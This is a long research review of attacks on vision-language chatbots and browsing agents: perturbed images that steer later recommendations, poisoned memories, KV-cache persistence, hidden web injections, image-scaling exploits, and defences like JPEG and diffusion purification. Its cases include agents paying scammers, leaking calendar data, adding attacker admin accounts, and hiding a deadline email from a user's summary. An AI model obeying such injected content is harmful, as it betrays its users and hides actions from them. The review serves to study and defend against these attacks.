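When a user shares a picture with a chatbot, the picture usually remains in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) exploit this with an attack they call Visual Memory Injection. In the scenario, a user finds a striking photo of a landmark online and asks a chatbot where it is. The chatbot answers correctly and helps with several unrelated questions. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the chatbot recommends the one the attacker chose. The other targets were a political party, a phone and a car that doesn't exist.

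They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and full access to the weights. Their measure of success is strict:

$$s = s_{\text{target}} \times s_{\text{context}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the attacker's recommendation appears in the answer to the trigger question, and the second is 1 if it appears in none of the earlier answers. Each is 0 otherwise. An image that makes the chatbot praise the stock in every reply therefore scores 0.

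The attack succeeded with at least some images on every model and for every target. It still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns and over 10,000 tokens, although the researchers had prepared the images with conversations of at most eight turns. Rewording the questions reduced success slightly. On two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, the images worked about as well as on the original.

An image that the researchers built to produce one immediate answer, as earlier attacks did, failed almost completely after the first turn, even though it stayed in the input. An attacker who wants a delayed effect has to plan for it when building the image.

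The chatbot tests were conversations about a single picture, whereas a browsing agent takes a new screenshot at every step, and keeping them all takes a lot of memory. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, cites a measurement in which five screenshots could need more than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. Many of the agents it describes replace old screenshots with short written notes. A product photo may therefore leave such an agent's input within a few steps, and the chatbot tests don't show whether its influence would last once newer screenshots replace it.

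### An image that enters long-term memory

Some agents also keep a long-term memory, a store outside the model that they search in later sessions. For an image to do harm this way, the agent must store it, retrieve it for some later task and then act on it:

$$P(\text{later harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

No experiment described here measures all three for a perturbed image that an agent met while browsing. Several measure one or two of them.

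Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) studied the last two in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* The memory systems in the study convert each past exchange, including any picture, into vectors. For each new question, they return the three stored entries with the closest vectors. The attacker alters a picture by up to 16/255 and has access only to public CLIP encoders, not to the agent's model or memory.

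The team tried two versions of the attack. In the first, which they call poisoning, the altered picture replaces one in an exchange about a real event, so the agent might remember a healthy meal as high-calorie. In the second, which they call injection, the picture arrives with a neutral message on a new topic, and nothing else in memory contradicts it. The agent might then remember a meal as free of an allergen it contained.

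Across five memory systems using GPT-4o, poisoning succeeded in 61.6% of cases and injection in 58.4%. The poisoning figure is a poor guide to how often the agent was wrong. Bouzidi and colleagues define it as the share of answers that resemble the attacker's picture, but it seems mostly to measure retrieval, because in all five systems it is about 89% of the rate at which the memory retrieved the altered image. The loss of correct answers was much smaller, at about 17%, partly because the text of the old conversation often contained the answer.

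The injection figure is more informative, because the agent's answer had to contain the false claim. It ranged from 37.5% on Mem0, a commercial memory product, to 81.3% on NGMemory, which stores memories as a graph. These differences may be partly due to chance, since every rate is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests only 16 questions per system. On average, the five systems repeated the false claim as often with the disguised picture as they did when the team stored the attacker's intended picture openly.

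Injection also worked on other closed models. With one memory system, success ranged from 48.8% on GPT-4o-mini to 81.3% on GPT-4.1. As in Wu's attack on GPT-4o's captions, the attack only has to make the model misread an image.

Bouzidi's team then tried to stop the injection on agents running GPT-4o-mini. Blurring the image before the model captioned it cut the attack's average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression cut it to 18.8%. Having a language model review captions before they were stored made no difference, because the false captions were fluent and plausible. The attacker had not prepared for blurring or compression, so one who had might succeed more often.

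In these tests, the picture always entered memory because a user shared it in a conversation. The team suggests that an agent could also store an altered picture from a web page, but did not test this.

### Written instructions in memory

The experiments closest to browsing use readable text. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a seller hides an instruction on a product page. The agent keeps a raw record of its shopping task, retrieves it during a later task on another site, and may then do something the user never requested, such as posting a favourable review.

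Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks. One instruction, meant to take effect when the agent ran into difficulties, worked on GPT-5-mini in 3.6% of later tasks. When they made the browser unreliable by dropping clicks and garbling typed text, the rate rose to 32.5%. GPT-5.2 followed a different instruction, worded like an urgent system message, in 22.3% of tasks with a normal browser. These rates cover only the last of the three steps, because the agent was given a contaminated record at the start of the later task.

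In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured the first step, which is getting an agent to store a malicious rule. A user gives the agent a document or picture and asks an unrelated question about it. Text inside the file tells the agent to remember a rule, such as adding an outsider to future calendar events. When the text was in a picture, Claude Code stored the rule in 47.5% of trials and OpenClaw in 54.5%, with both running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. With plain text files, the rates were above 90%.

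In new sessions, the stored rules caused Claude Code to leak private information in 81.7% of trials and OpenClaw in 55.5%, averaged over all file types. If stored rules from pictures worked as well as those from other files, an attack would both store a rule and leak information about 39% of the time on Claude Code and 30% on OpenClaw. These figures don't apply to perturbations, because a person could read the instructions in the pictures.

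In Huang's tests, the agent was given the malicious file. On a real page, the attacker's content competes with other content. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested an agent on a feed in which one post in twenty contained false information. In one test on financial topics, the agent saved the false content in 60.0% of runs, but its later behaviour changed in only 33.3%, and in 20.0% when it could also search the web.

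Of these web-agent attacks, only *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a perturbation. The attacker writes text and pictures directly into an agent's memory, and a special pattern on a web page later triggers their retrieval. The highest success rate was 99.15%. In a comparison on one model, text alone succeeded 73.6% of the time, adding faint lettering to a picture raised this to 84.9%, and adding a perturbation as well raised it to 94.0%, so text accounted for most of the success. The attack also assumes write access to the memory of a shopper's agent, which an ordinary seller doesn't have and which would probably be the hardest part to get.

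### An early case of images spreading between agents

The idea that an image could spread through agents' memory goes back at least to *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents chatting in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of recent pictures. In every chat, one agent chose a picture from its album and asked the other about it, and the other saved a copy. The researchers put one adversarial image into one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all the agents were producing harmful questions and answers.

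The team described the spread with an equation from epidemiology. If $c$ is the share of agents that carry the image, then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta\,c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The 2 appears because only half the agents ask questions in each round. When few agents carry the image, $1-c$ is close to 1, so the share grows only if $\beta > 2\gamma$, and otherwise the image dies out. Albums drop their oldest picture when full, so a shorter album raises $\gamma$ and slows the spread.

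The simulation favored the attacker because the agents all used the same model and were designed to show each other images. Browsing agents that work for different shoppers don't normally show each other images, though they might spread one if they reposted it or shared a memory.

### State that outlives the image

The fourth kind of persistence comes from the way models save work. To write each new token, a model compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for every earlier token, called the key. The comparison produces the attention weights described earlier. The model then uses those weights to add up another set of vectors, called values:

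$$o_t = \sum_i w_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of token $i$, and the sum runs over the tokens up to position $t$. The weight $w_{t,i}$ comes from the score $q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$, where $q_t$ is the query, $k_i$ is the key and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the conversation grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them.

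The model repeats this calculation in many layers. After the first layer, a word's key and value also depend on whatever came before it, including any image. The cached version of the sentence "This lamp has a brass base" therefore differs according to which photo preceded it. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, write the difference for a passage $R_2$ as

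$$\Delta_{R_2} = C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2} - C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$$

The first cache comes from processing $R_2$ after earlier material, and the second from processing $R_2$ alone. If the software deletes the earlier material but keeps the first cache, that cache still differs from the second.

Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image could exploit this in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*. They used Schlarmann and Hein's scenario but hid the image from the model just before the trigger question, while keeping the cache for the rest of the conversation. The original attack's success rate fell to 0%, so adversarial images don't automatically have this kind of influence.

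The team then built images to keep working after they were removed, again with a budget of 8/255 and access to the weights. On Qwen3-VL, these succeeded in about 80 to 90% of cases for the stock and the political party, and in 40 to 60% for the car and the phone. The team used landmark photos for the first pair and everyday photos for the second, so either the targets or the photos could explain the gap. The attack also worked when the model lost access to the image right after its first answer. On Gemma-4-12B, which has a different attention design, the attack succeeded in over 90% of cases with up to three unrelated turns before the trigger, and in 73% with six.

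An image's influence usually faded as the conversation grew. For the phone, success fell to about 20% in the longest conversations. Images that the team prepared with longer conversations kept their influence longer. After 100 turns, they still worked for 85% of the photos if the team kept the best of three altered versions of each photo, but for 42% on average across versions.

The repeated-exposure formula fits reasonably well here. Three independent attempts at 42% would succeed at least once about 80% of the time ($1-0.58^3\approx0.80$). However, the attempts here are three different images, not three visits to the same one. The 85% is also slightly inflated because the team chose the best version using the same conversations on which it reported the result.

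### Locating the effect in the cache

An altered image might also have worked by changing the wording of the earlier replies, so that the text itself led to the recommendation. Dobre and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation by swapping caches. They recorded a conversation about the altered image, then ran exactly the same text through the model with the clean image instead, which gave them two caches with the same text but different images. They did the same with a conversation that was originally about the clean image. In each case, they then hid the image and asked the trigger question.

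| Conversation text came from | Cache computed with | Success, images built for late removal | Success, images built for early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered image | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Clean image | 0% | 0% |
| Clean image | Altered image | 57% | 92% |
| Clean image | Clean image | 0% | 0% |

The first row is 100% because the team included only cases where the attack had already worked. The second row is the most important, because the attack never worked when the cache came from the clean image, even though the full text of the attacked conversation was kept. In the third row, the altered image's cache often produced the recommendation even with text from a clean conversation.

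The team also swapped only part of the cache. The cache of the first exchange was enough in 76% of cases for images built for early removal, but in only 7% for images built for late removal. This suggests that the late-removal images spread their influence over several turns.

The successful attacks shifted the model's internal state in a similar direction, and the size of the shift separated successes from failures well. The team measured the shift by comparing the altered image with its clean original, which a defender wouldn't have, so the method can't yet be used as a detector.

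Dobre's team had white-box access and did not test the images on unfamiliar models. Their experiments, like those of Schlarmann and Hein and of Bouzidi's team, used conversations rather than live browsing. A recommendation in a chat is easier to score than a purchase, and no new screenshots arrived between the image and the trigger.

### Which designs keep the influence

The cache matters only if the software deletes an image but keeps what the model computed from it. Ordinary prompt caching doesn't do this. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the system reuses the cache only up to the first change in a request and reprocesses everything after that. So if the software removes an early image, the model processes all the later text again without it. According to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page for Claude, reuse there also requires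 identical text and images.

Agents that work from screenshots have a reason to use riskier designs because their caches can reach several gigabytes within fifty steps, according to *ST-Lite* (2026), which proposes a way to compress them. Compression methods delete the entries that seem least useful and keep the others unchanged. If they delete an image's entries but keep those of the words that followed, the image may still influence the agent through the path that Dobre's team found. The team simulated this by hiding images and did not attack an agent that used such a method.

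A summary can also carry the influence if the system keeps the summary's cache. Dobre's team had the model summarise the conversation, then kept only the system prompt and the summary. The attack succeeded in 89% of conversations when the image stayed visible until the model wrote the summary, and in 70% when the model lost access to the image after its first answer. The summary never mentioned the attacker's recommendation, so someone reading it would have found nothing wrong. These rates again come from the best of three versions of each image.

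Other agents store their history as vectors from the start. Bai and colleagues describe one that compresses a whole browsing session into eight vectors. Such a memory could plausibly preserve an image's influence in the same way, but Dobre's experiments didn't test this.

The risk could spread to other people who share a cache. Zhu's team used only a chat interface to plant misleading reasoning in a shared store, and the system later gave the attacker's answer to related questions in 16% to 46% of cases. This is weaker evidence about hidden state than the cache swap, because the attack used text and the stored reply contained the attacker's answer. *HijackKV* (2026), another text attack on shared caches, identifies a practical obstacle. Popular passages are the most likely to reach a victim, but the cache probably already holds clean copies of them.

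Rebuilding the model's state from text should remove the image's influence through the cache. In the cache swap, the attacked conversation became harmless once the model reprocessed it with a clean image. Dobre's team did not test the simplest case, a fresh session that reads only the text of the summary, but that session would have no state left from the image. The software also has to leave the image out when it rebuilds the state, or the model will read it again.

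Rebuilding takes time and memory, and Dobre's team cites evidence that it lowers accuracy on long reasoning tasks. It also doesn't help if the attacker's content is already in the text. A false caption in long-term memory, or a rule that the agent recorded as its user's preference, will remain after every rebuild until someone deletes it.

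## What is known from deployed agents?

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of anyone using a universal adversarial image, or any other adversarial perturbation, against a browsing agent outside research. Attackers do plant instructions for AI agents on live websites, and security researchers have hijacked commercial products with images. In every case where the method is clear, however, the instructions were written in words, sometimes ones that people would easily miss.

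A malicious page on the live web shows that someone is attempting an attack, but rarely whether an agent followed its instructions. A demonstration on a real product shows that an attack can work, though the researcher is usually the only victim. Controlled tests can measure how often attacks succeed, and all the evidence on perturbations so far comes from such tests. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another example, uses perturbed images to control the sentiment or point of view of a model's answers about those images.

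### Malicious pages on the live web

The most alarming recent claim is that two campaigns against AI agents caused financial losses. It comes from the AI-generated summary of the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The security firm that found the campaigns documented less than the summary describes.

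Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site for a Python library. Text hidden from human visitors instructed agents to buy a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency, to fix an error. The scammer's wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none were for the amount the site requested, so they aren't evidence that an agent ever paid.

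Zscaler then tested the site on its own agent, which could browse and make payments without a spending limit. No real money was at risk. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 treated the fake site as genuine when given the page alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given the page alone. No model made the mistake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Both campaigns relied on hidden page text and metadata, without any images.

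*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a wider range of attacks. The team found 22 techniques for writing and hiding injected prompts on live sites. One page advertising dubious "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts, aimed at AI systems that check advertisements for scams. They included text drawn on a canvas, a part of the page that the browser renders as graphics. This is the closest any of these live attacks came to using an image, and it still contained words. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker.

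Google searched for injections on a much larger scale, using a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, had Gemini classify the results and reviewed them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most were unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish a count, so it's hard to tell how many more cases that was.

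Google's scan searched an archive that leaves out most social media, and it could only find written phrases. It would have missed a perturbed product photo even if the photo had been in the archive, because the photo contains no such phrase.

### Images that hijacked commercial products

The Comet attack described earlier used faint text that people overlook. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used text-recognition software to extract the words before passing them to the model, though they couldn't confirm this. If they are right, an adversarial perturbation would have had no effect by this route, because it contains no text for the software to extract.

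Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, without giving a date for a fix. Even if Perplexity did release a fix, it may not have worked. According to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, Perplexity patched an earlier Comet flaw within days of Brave's report in July 2025, but retesting showed that the patch was incomplete.

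Chaikin and Sahib also found that visible text on a page could hijack Fellou, another AI browser. The user only had to ask the browser to visit the page. Brave makes a competing browser, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such flaws.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated an attack using images that looked harmless at full size but showed text when software shrank them for the model. When a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, it sent data from the user's calendar to an outside email address without asking. The researchers had connected it to an automation service whose default settings approved every action. Similar images worked on Gemini's website, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark.

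The abstract for Trail of Bits' talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) mentions "invisible pixel perturbations", so the attack is easy to confuse with those by Han's team or Seip and Hein's team. The computed pixel changes exploit the resizing software rather than the model, which receives readable text. The attacker therefore doesn't need the model's weights but does need to know how the product shrinks images. Trail of Bits had to work this out separately for each system, so one image wouldn't necessarily work on all of them.

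The firm recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users a preview of exactly what the model receives. Neither is an easy fix for a browsing agent, because shrinking screenshots can make its clicks more accurate and a preview is little help if nobody is watching. The firm considers broader protections stronger, such as requiring the user to explicitly confirm before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

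In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep announced an attack it calls InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a developer who asks a model to add an information page to a website, using material from a public code repository. The model adds the page, but it also follows instructions hidden in an image in the repository and adds a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. The developer sees no sign that anything else has changed.

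InkJect also uses text. In *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* ("A seemingly blank picture is a full-fledged command for AI"), Antipov (2026) describes two versions, drawing on DeepKeep's own account. One uses lettering that people can barely see, and the other distorts the lettering enough to defeat text-recognition filters. Both worked on all four models DeepKeep tested: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep says these models would have refused the same commands written as ordinary text.

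If that is right, the models' training against injected text carries over poorly to text inside images. But DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and neither Davison nor Antipov gives a success rate or says whether one unchanged image worked on all four models. DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither article mentions a fix.

The same month, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported that an image could make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data. The summary doesn't specify whether the image used text or a perturbation, so the case is not evidence for either method.

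### The rates that developers publish

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a 0% success rate for attacks on browser agents running the model across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic describes resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browser use as the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8.

If the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level ($0.977^{129}\approx 0.05$). A real attacker may also use a method that the scenarios don't include.

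In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. These results predate Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card also has a section on prompt injection.

Attacks are much more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

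If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78% after about eight attempts. It took up to 200, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to exploit and others were very hard. A seller who uploads one untested photo is closer to the one-attempt case, while an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same product is closer to the 200-attempt case.

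For browser use, Anthropic has published rates with and without safeguards for four models from 2025. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment:

| Model | No extra safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

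The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. The weakest of the four models was safer with them than Opus 4.5 was without them.

These percentages are shares of individual attacks, not of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded, so there may be a few environments where attacks usually work. If successes were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, would succeed at least once about three quarters of the time ($1-0.986^{100}\approx 0.76$). The Opus 4.6 results suggest that this estimate is too high, since successes there were clearly not independent.

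None of these rates measures resistance to image perturbations. One Anthropic system card's table of contents lists outside red teaming, a bug bounty, and tests of coding, computer use and browser use, but has no heading for perturbed images. Some testers may have tried perturbations, but a combined success rate wouldn't show how often those worked. A low success rate for written injections is weak evidence of resistance to perturbations, because training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't necessarily stop a perturbed photo from changing which lamp it selects.

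The clearest figures for OpenAI and Google models come from outside testers. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, while rates on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be solved, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

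### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan worked with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes to run the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved software tools, 15 coding and eight operating a computer through screenshots. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. For the computer scenarios, the organisers built simple booking sites, moderation dashboards and approval pages, and let participants place text in areas such as sidebars and advertisements.

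In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed it. Concealment matters because users often see only that answer.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

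Overall, attacks on screenshot-based agents succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools and 2.51% for coding agents. The rate for screenshot-based agents varied widely between models. It was 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly double that model's rate with other tools, and 1.1% for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.6% with other tools.

Some parts of the design raised the rates and others lowered them. Participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. However, the rates count every draft that participants tried, including the three quarters they never submitted for judging. Among submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning on most models, and developers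 have since released newer models.

The competition tested written attacks, including text visible in screenshots, but not image perturbations, so these rates and the transfer results described earlier apply only to written attacks.

### What the absence of reports means

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against widespread, destructive attacks that use perturbed images. If pictures on popular sites were making agents delete files or empty accounts, some victims would probably notice, and investigators would have logs to examine.

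It is much weaker evidence against a few quiet ones. Suppose $k$ perturbed images are in use and each has an independent chance $d$ of leading to a public report. The chance that no report appears is

$$(1-d)^k$$

If $d$ is 1%, the chance of no reports is about 60% with 50 images and below 1% with 500. Nobody knows the value of $d$, but it could be very low for an image that influences purchases. A user who asks for a desk lamp and receives one has little reason to suspect the photo. Even a suspicious user would struggle to prove manipulation without the exact file, the agent's screenshots and access to the same model. The seller might also have chosen an unusually appealing photo without altering it for AI agents.

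The large web scans look for words, so they don't show whether attackers use adversarial images. The number of research papers doesn't show this either, because researchers study many attacks that criminals never adopt.

### Why an attacker might prefer text

Google's researchers expect attackers to weigh costs against benefits. A rough formula for an attacker's expected gain is

$$G = nsv - c - qL$$

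Here $n$ is the number of agents that see the content, $s$ is the success rate across them, and $v$ is the value of each success. Preparing the attack costs $c$, and the attacker loses $L$ with probability $q$ if someone discovers it.

Text has a low $c$ because anyone can write and revise it. It can also have a higher $s$ when the visiting agents run on different models. The photo in the earlier example works only on the model used by a tenth of the agents, and its overall success rate is 9%. A written message that works 20% of the time on every model would do more than twice as well. Readable text also did better than perturbations built without the model's weights in the experiments Li's team ran on commercial models.

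An attacker who can persuade someone to install a browser extension has a simpler option that doesn't require an image. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that researchers at Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another installed extension make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

A perturbation's main advantage is a low $q$, because shoppers and text filters are unlikely to notice it. A low $q$ matters most to a seller with an established shop to lose. In Seip and Hein's tests on open models, perturbed photos were also more than twice as effective as a visible label asking the agent to choose the product. A perturbation could already be the better choice for a seller who wants more purchases and knows that many shoppers' agents run on one public model.

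Better defences against text could make perturbations attractive to more attackers. DeepKeep's results suggest that attackers already have a reason to move instructions from page text into images. If filters become as good as models at reading faint and distorted lettering, images without words will be more useful to attackers. A reliable way to transfer perturbations to closed models would matter even more, since it would remove the main limit on $s$. Google's researchers expect attackers to automate their work with AI agents, which would reduce $c$ for both approaches.

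The number of potential targets is growing. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents, though many of those agents never browse an online shop. Brave plans to add agentic browsing to its consumer browser, which has more than 100 million users.

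## Can cleaning the image or hardening the vision model stop the attack?

A defender can try to damage a perturbation before the model reads the screenshot, or train the vision encoder to react to it less. Both stop some attacks, but how well they work depends largely on whether the attacker prepared for them. Both can also make an agent worse at reading ordinary pages.

### How each method removes a perturbation

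JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture. It then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step $Q$. If the original strength lies a distance $r$ from the nearest multiple, a change $d$ disappears whenever

$$|d| < \frac{Q}{2} - r$$

Suppose the step is 10 and the original strength is 42, which rounds to 40. Then $r$ is 2, and any change smaller than 3 vanishes. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so they remove larger perturbations, along with fabric texture and the thin strokes of small print. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the share of waves that should round back this way with how often a model gave the right answer after compression. The correlation was positive but weak (0.19 on photos containing text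 and 0.26 on shop pages), so rounding seems to explain only part of the protection.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Opposite changes in neighbouring pixels cancel out, but a change spread over a wide area survives almost intact. Large objects also survive, but the edges of letters soften.

Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With three bits per colour, there are 8 levels, about 36 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rounding usually removes a perturbation of 8 steps, but in roughly a fifth of cases (8/36) the perturbation pushes the value over a rounding boundary and the change grows to about 36 steps. A perturbation of 64 steps always crosses at least one boundary, so this method does little against it. The picture also loses its smooth shading, and pale text can merge into the background.

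Adding noise to an image may weaken the attack, even though the perturbation is still there. A real model's gradients change when the image changes, so a perturbation computed for one exact image may no longer work once every pixel has changed. The rough sum used earlier to explain gradients doesn't show this because it treats the gradients as fixed, so the perturbation would keep its full effect on a noisy image. Strong noise also hides the detail the agent needs.

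Diffusion purification rebuilds the picture. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into plausible clean ones. The defender first adds noise on purpose:

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\;x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;z$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the perturbed picture, $z$ is random noise, and $t$ is the noise level, from 0 to 1. As $t$ rises, $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the mixture contains less of the picture and more noise. The generator then removes the noise and fills in whatever the noise hid.

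DiffPure, an early method, uses a noise level of 0.075. With the noise schedule in Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, and colours scaled from −1 to 1, the typical noise at that level is about 32 of the 255 colour steps. This is four times the size of an 8-step perturbation, so little of the pattern remains for the generator to restore. The noise can also erase small letters, which the generator may replace with shapes that only look like letters.

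### Why JPEG stopped one attack and only weakened another

Simple image cleaning affected the two main attacks on shopping agents very differently. The table compares WebMirage with PRAC, the attack by Seip and Hein that draws a model's attention to one photo. The noise rows pair settings of similar strength.

| Cleaning method | WebMirage success | Clean accuracy in the WebMirage test | PRAC success on Qwen3-VL |
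|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% | 93.3% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% | 21.6% |
| Blur | 82.5% | 100% | 25.1% |
| Noise, typically 4 to 5 steps | 81.4% | 90.2% | 50.7% |
| Noise, typically 8 to 9 steps | 45.7% | 58.5% | 20.6% |

JPEG compression reduced PRAC's success rate on one model almost to that of an unaltered photo. On the three other models that Seip and Hein tested, the attack succeeded in 19.2% to 27.5% of trials after compression. Against WebMirage, only the strongest noise halved the success rate, and it also made the agent fail four in ten ordinary tasks.

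WebMirage had a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 budget, and Han and colleagues tested cleaning only at the larger one. They had also prepared their images for resizing.

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, preparing images for resizing and compression helped the attack survive them, with the budget unchanged. Without a defence, images with broad patterns but no such preparation made an agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 shop pages. After a simulated upload that halved the photo's width and height, compressed it and enlarged it again, they succeeded on only 2. Images prepared for this kind of processing succeeded on 37 pages before the upload and 31 after it.

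Seip and Hein found the same effect in their own attack. When they rebuilt their photos with JPEG compression included in the search, success on compressed photos rose from 21.6% to 53.3% on Qwen3-VL, and from 22.6% to 41.3% on average across four models. A larger budget and a sturdier pattern therefore probably explain most of the difference between the two attacks, though nobody has varied these factors while keeping the models and pages the same.

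JPEG compression probably lowers clean accuracy by less than the 10.7 points Han's team measured. The team kept only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Lin's team measured a drop of 4.0 points at the same quality setting, on a set of shop pages that included some the agent got wrong from the start.

The contrast is much larger for noise. In Lin's shop, noise with a typical size of 16 steps lowered clean performance by 3.4 points, while weaker noise lowered it by 41.5 points for the agents in Han's study. Those agents ran on older models and mostly visited real websites, which are more crowded than a page with five product cards. How much a defense lowers one agent's clean performance is evidently a poor guide to how much it will lower another's.

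Seip and Hein did not measure how much cleaning hurts the agent's performance on images without an attack. They point out that JPEG compression changed some colour values by more than 100 steps, far beyond the attacker's limit of 8. But a defender doesn't have to hide the changes, so their size matters only if they cause the agent to make more mistakes.

### Purifiers designed for vision-language models

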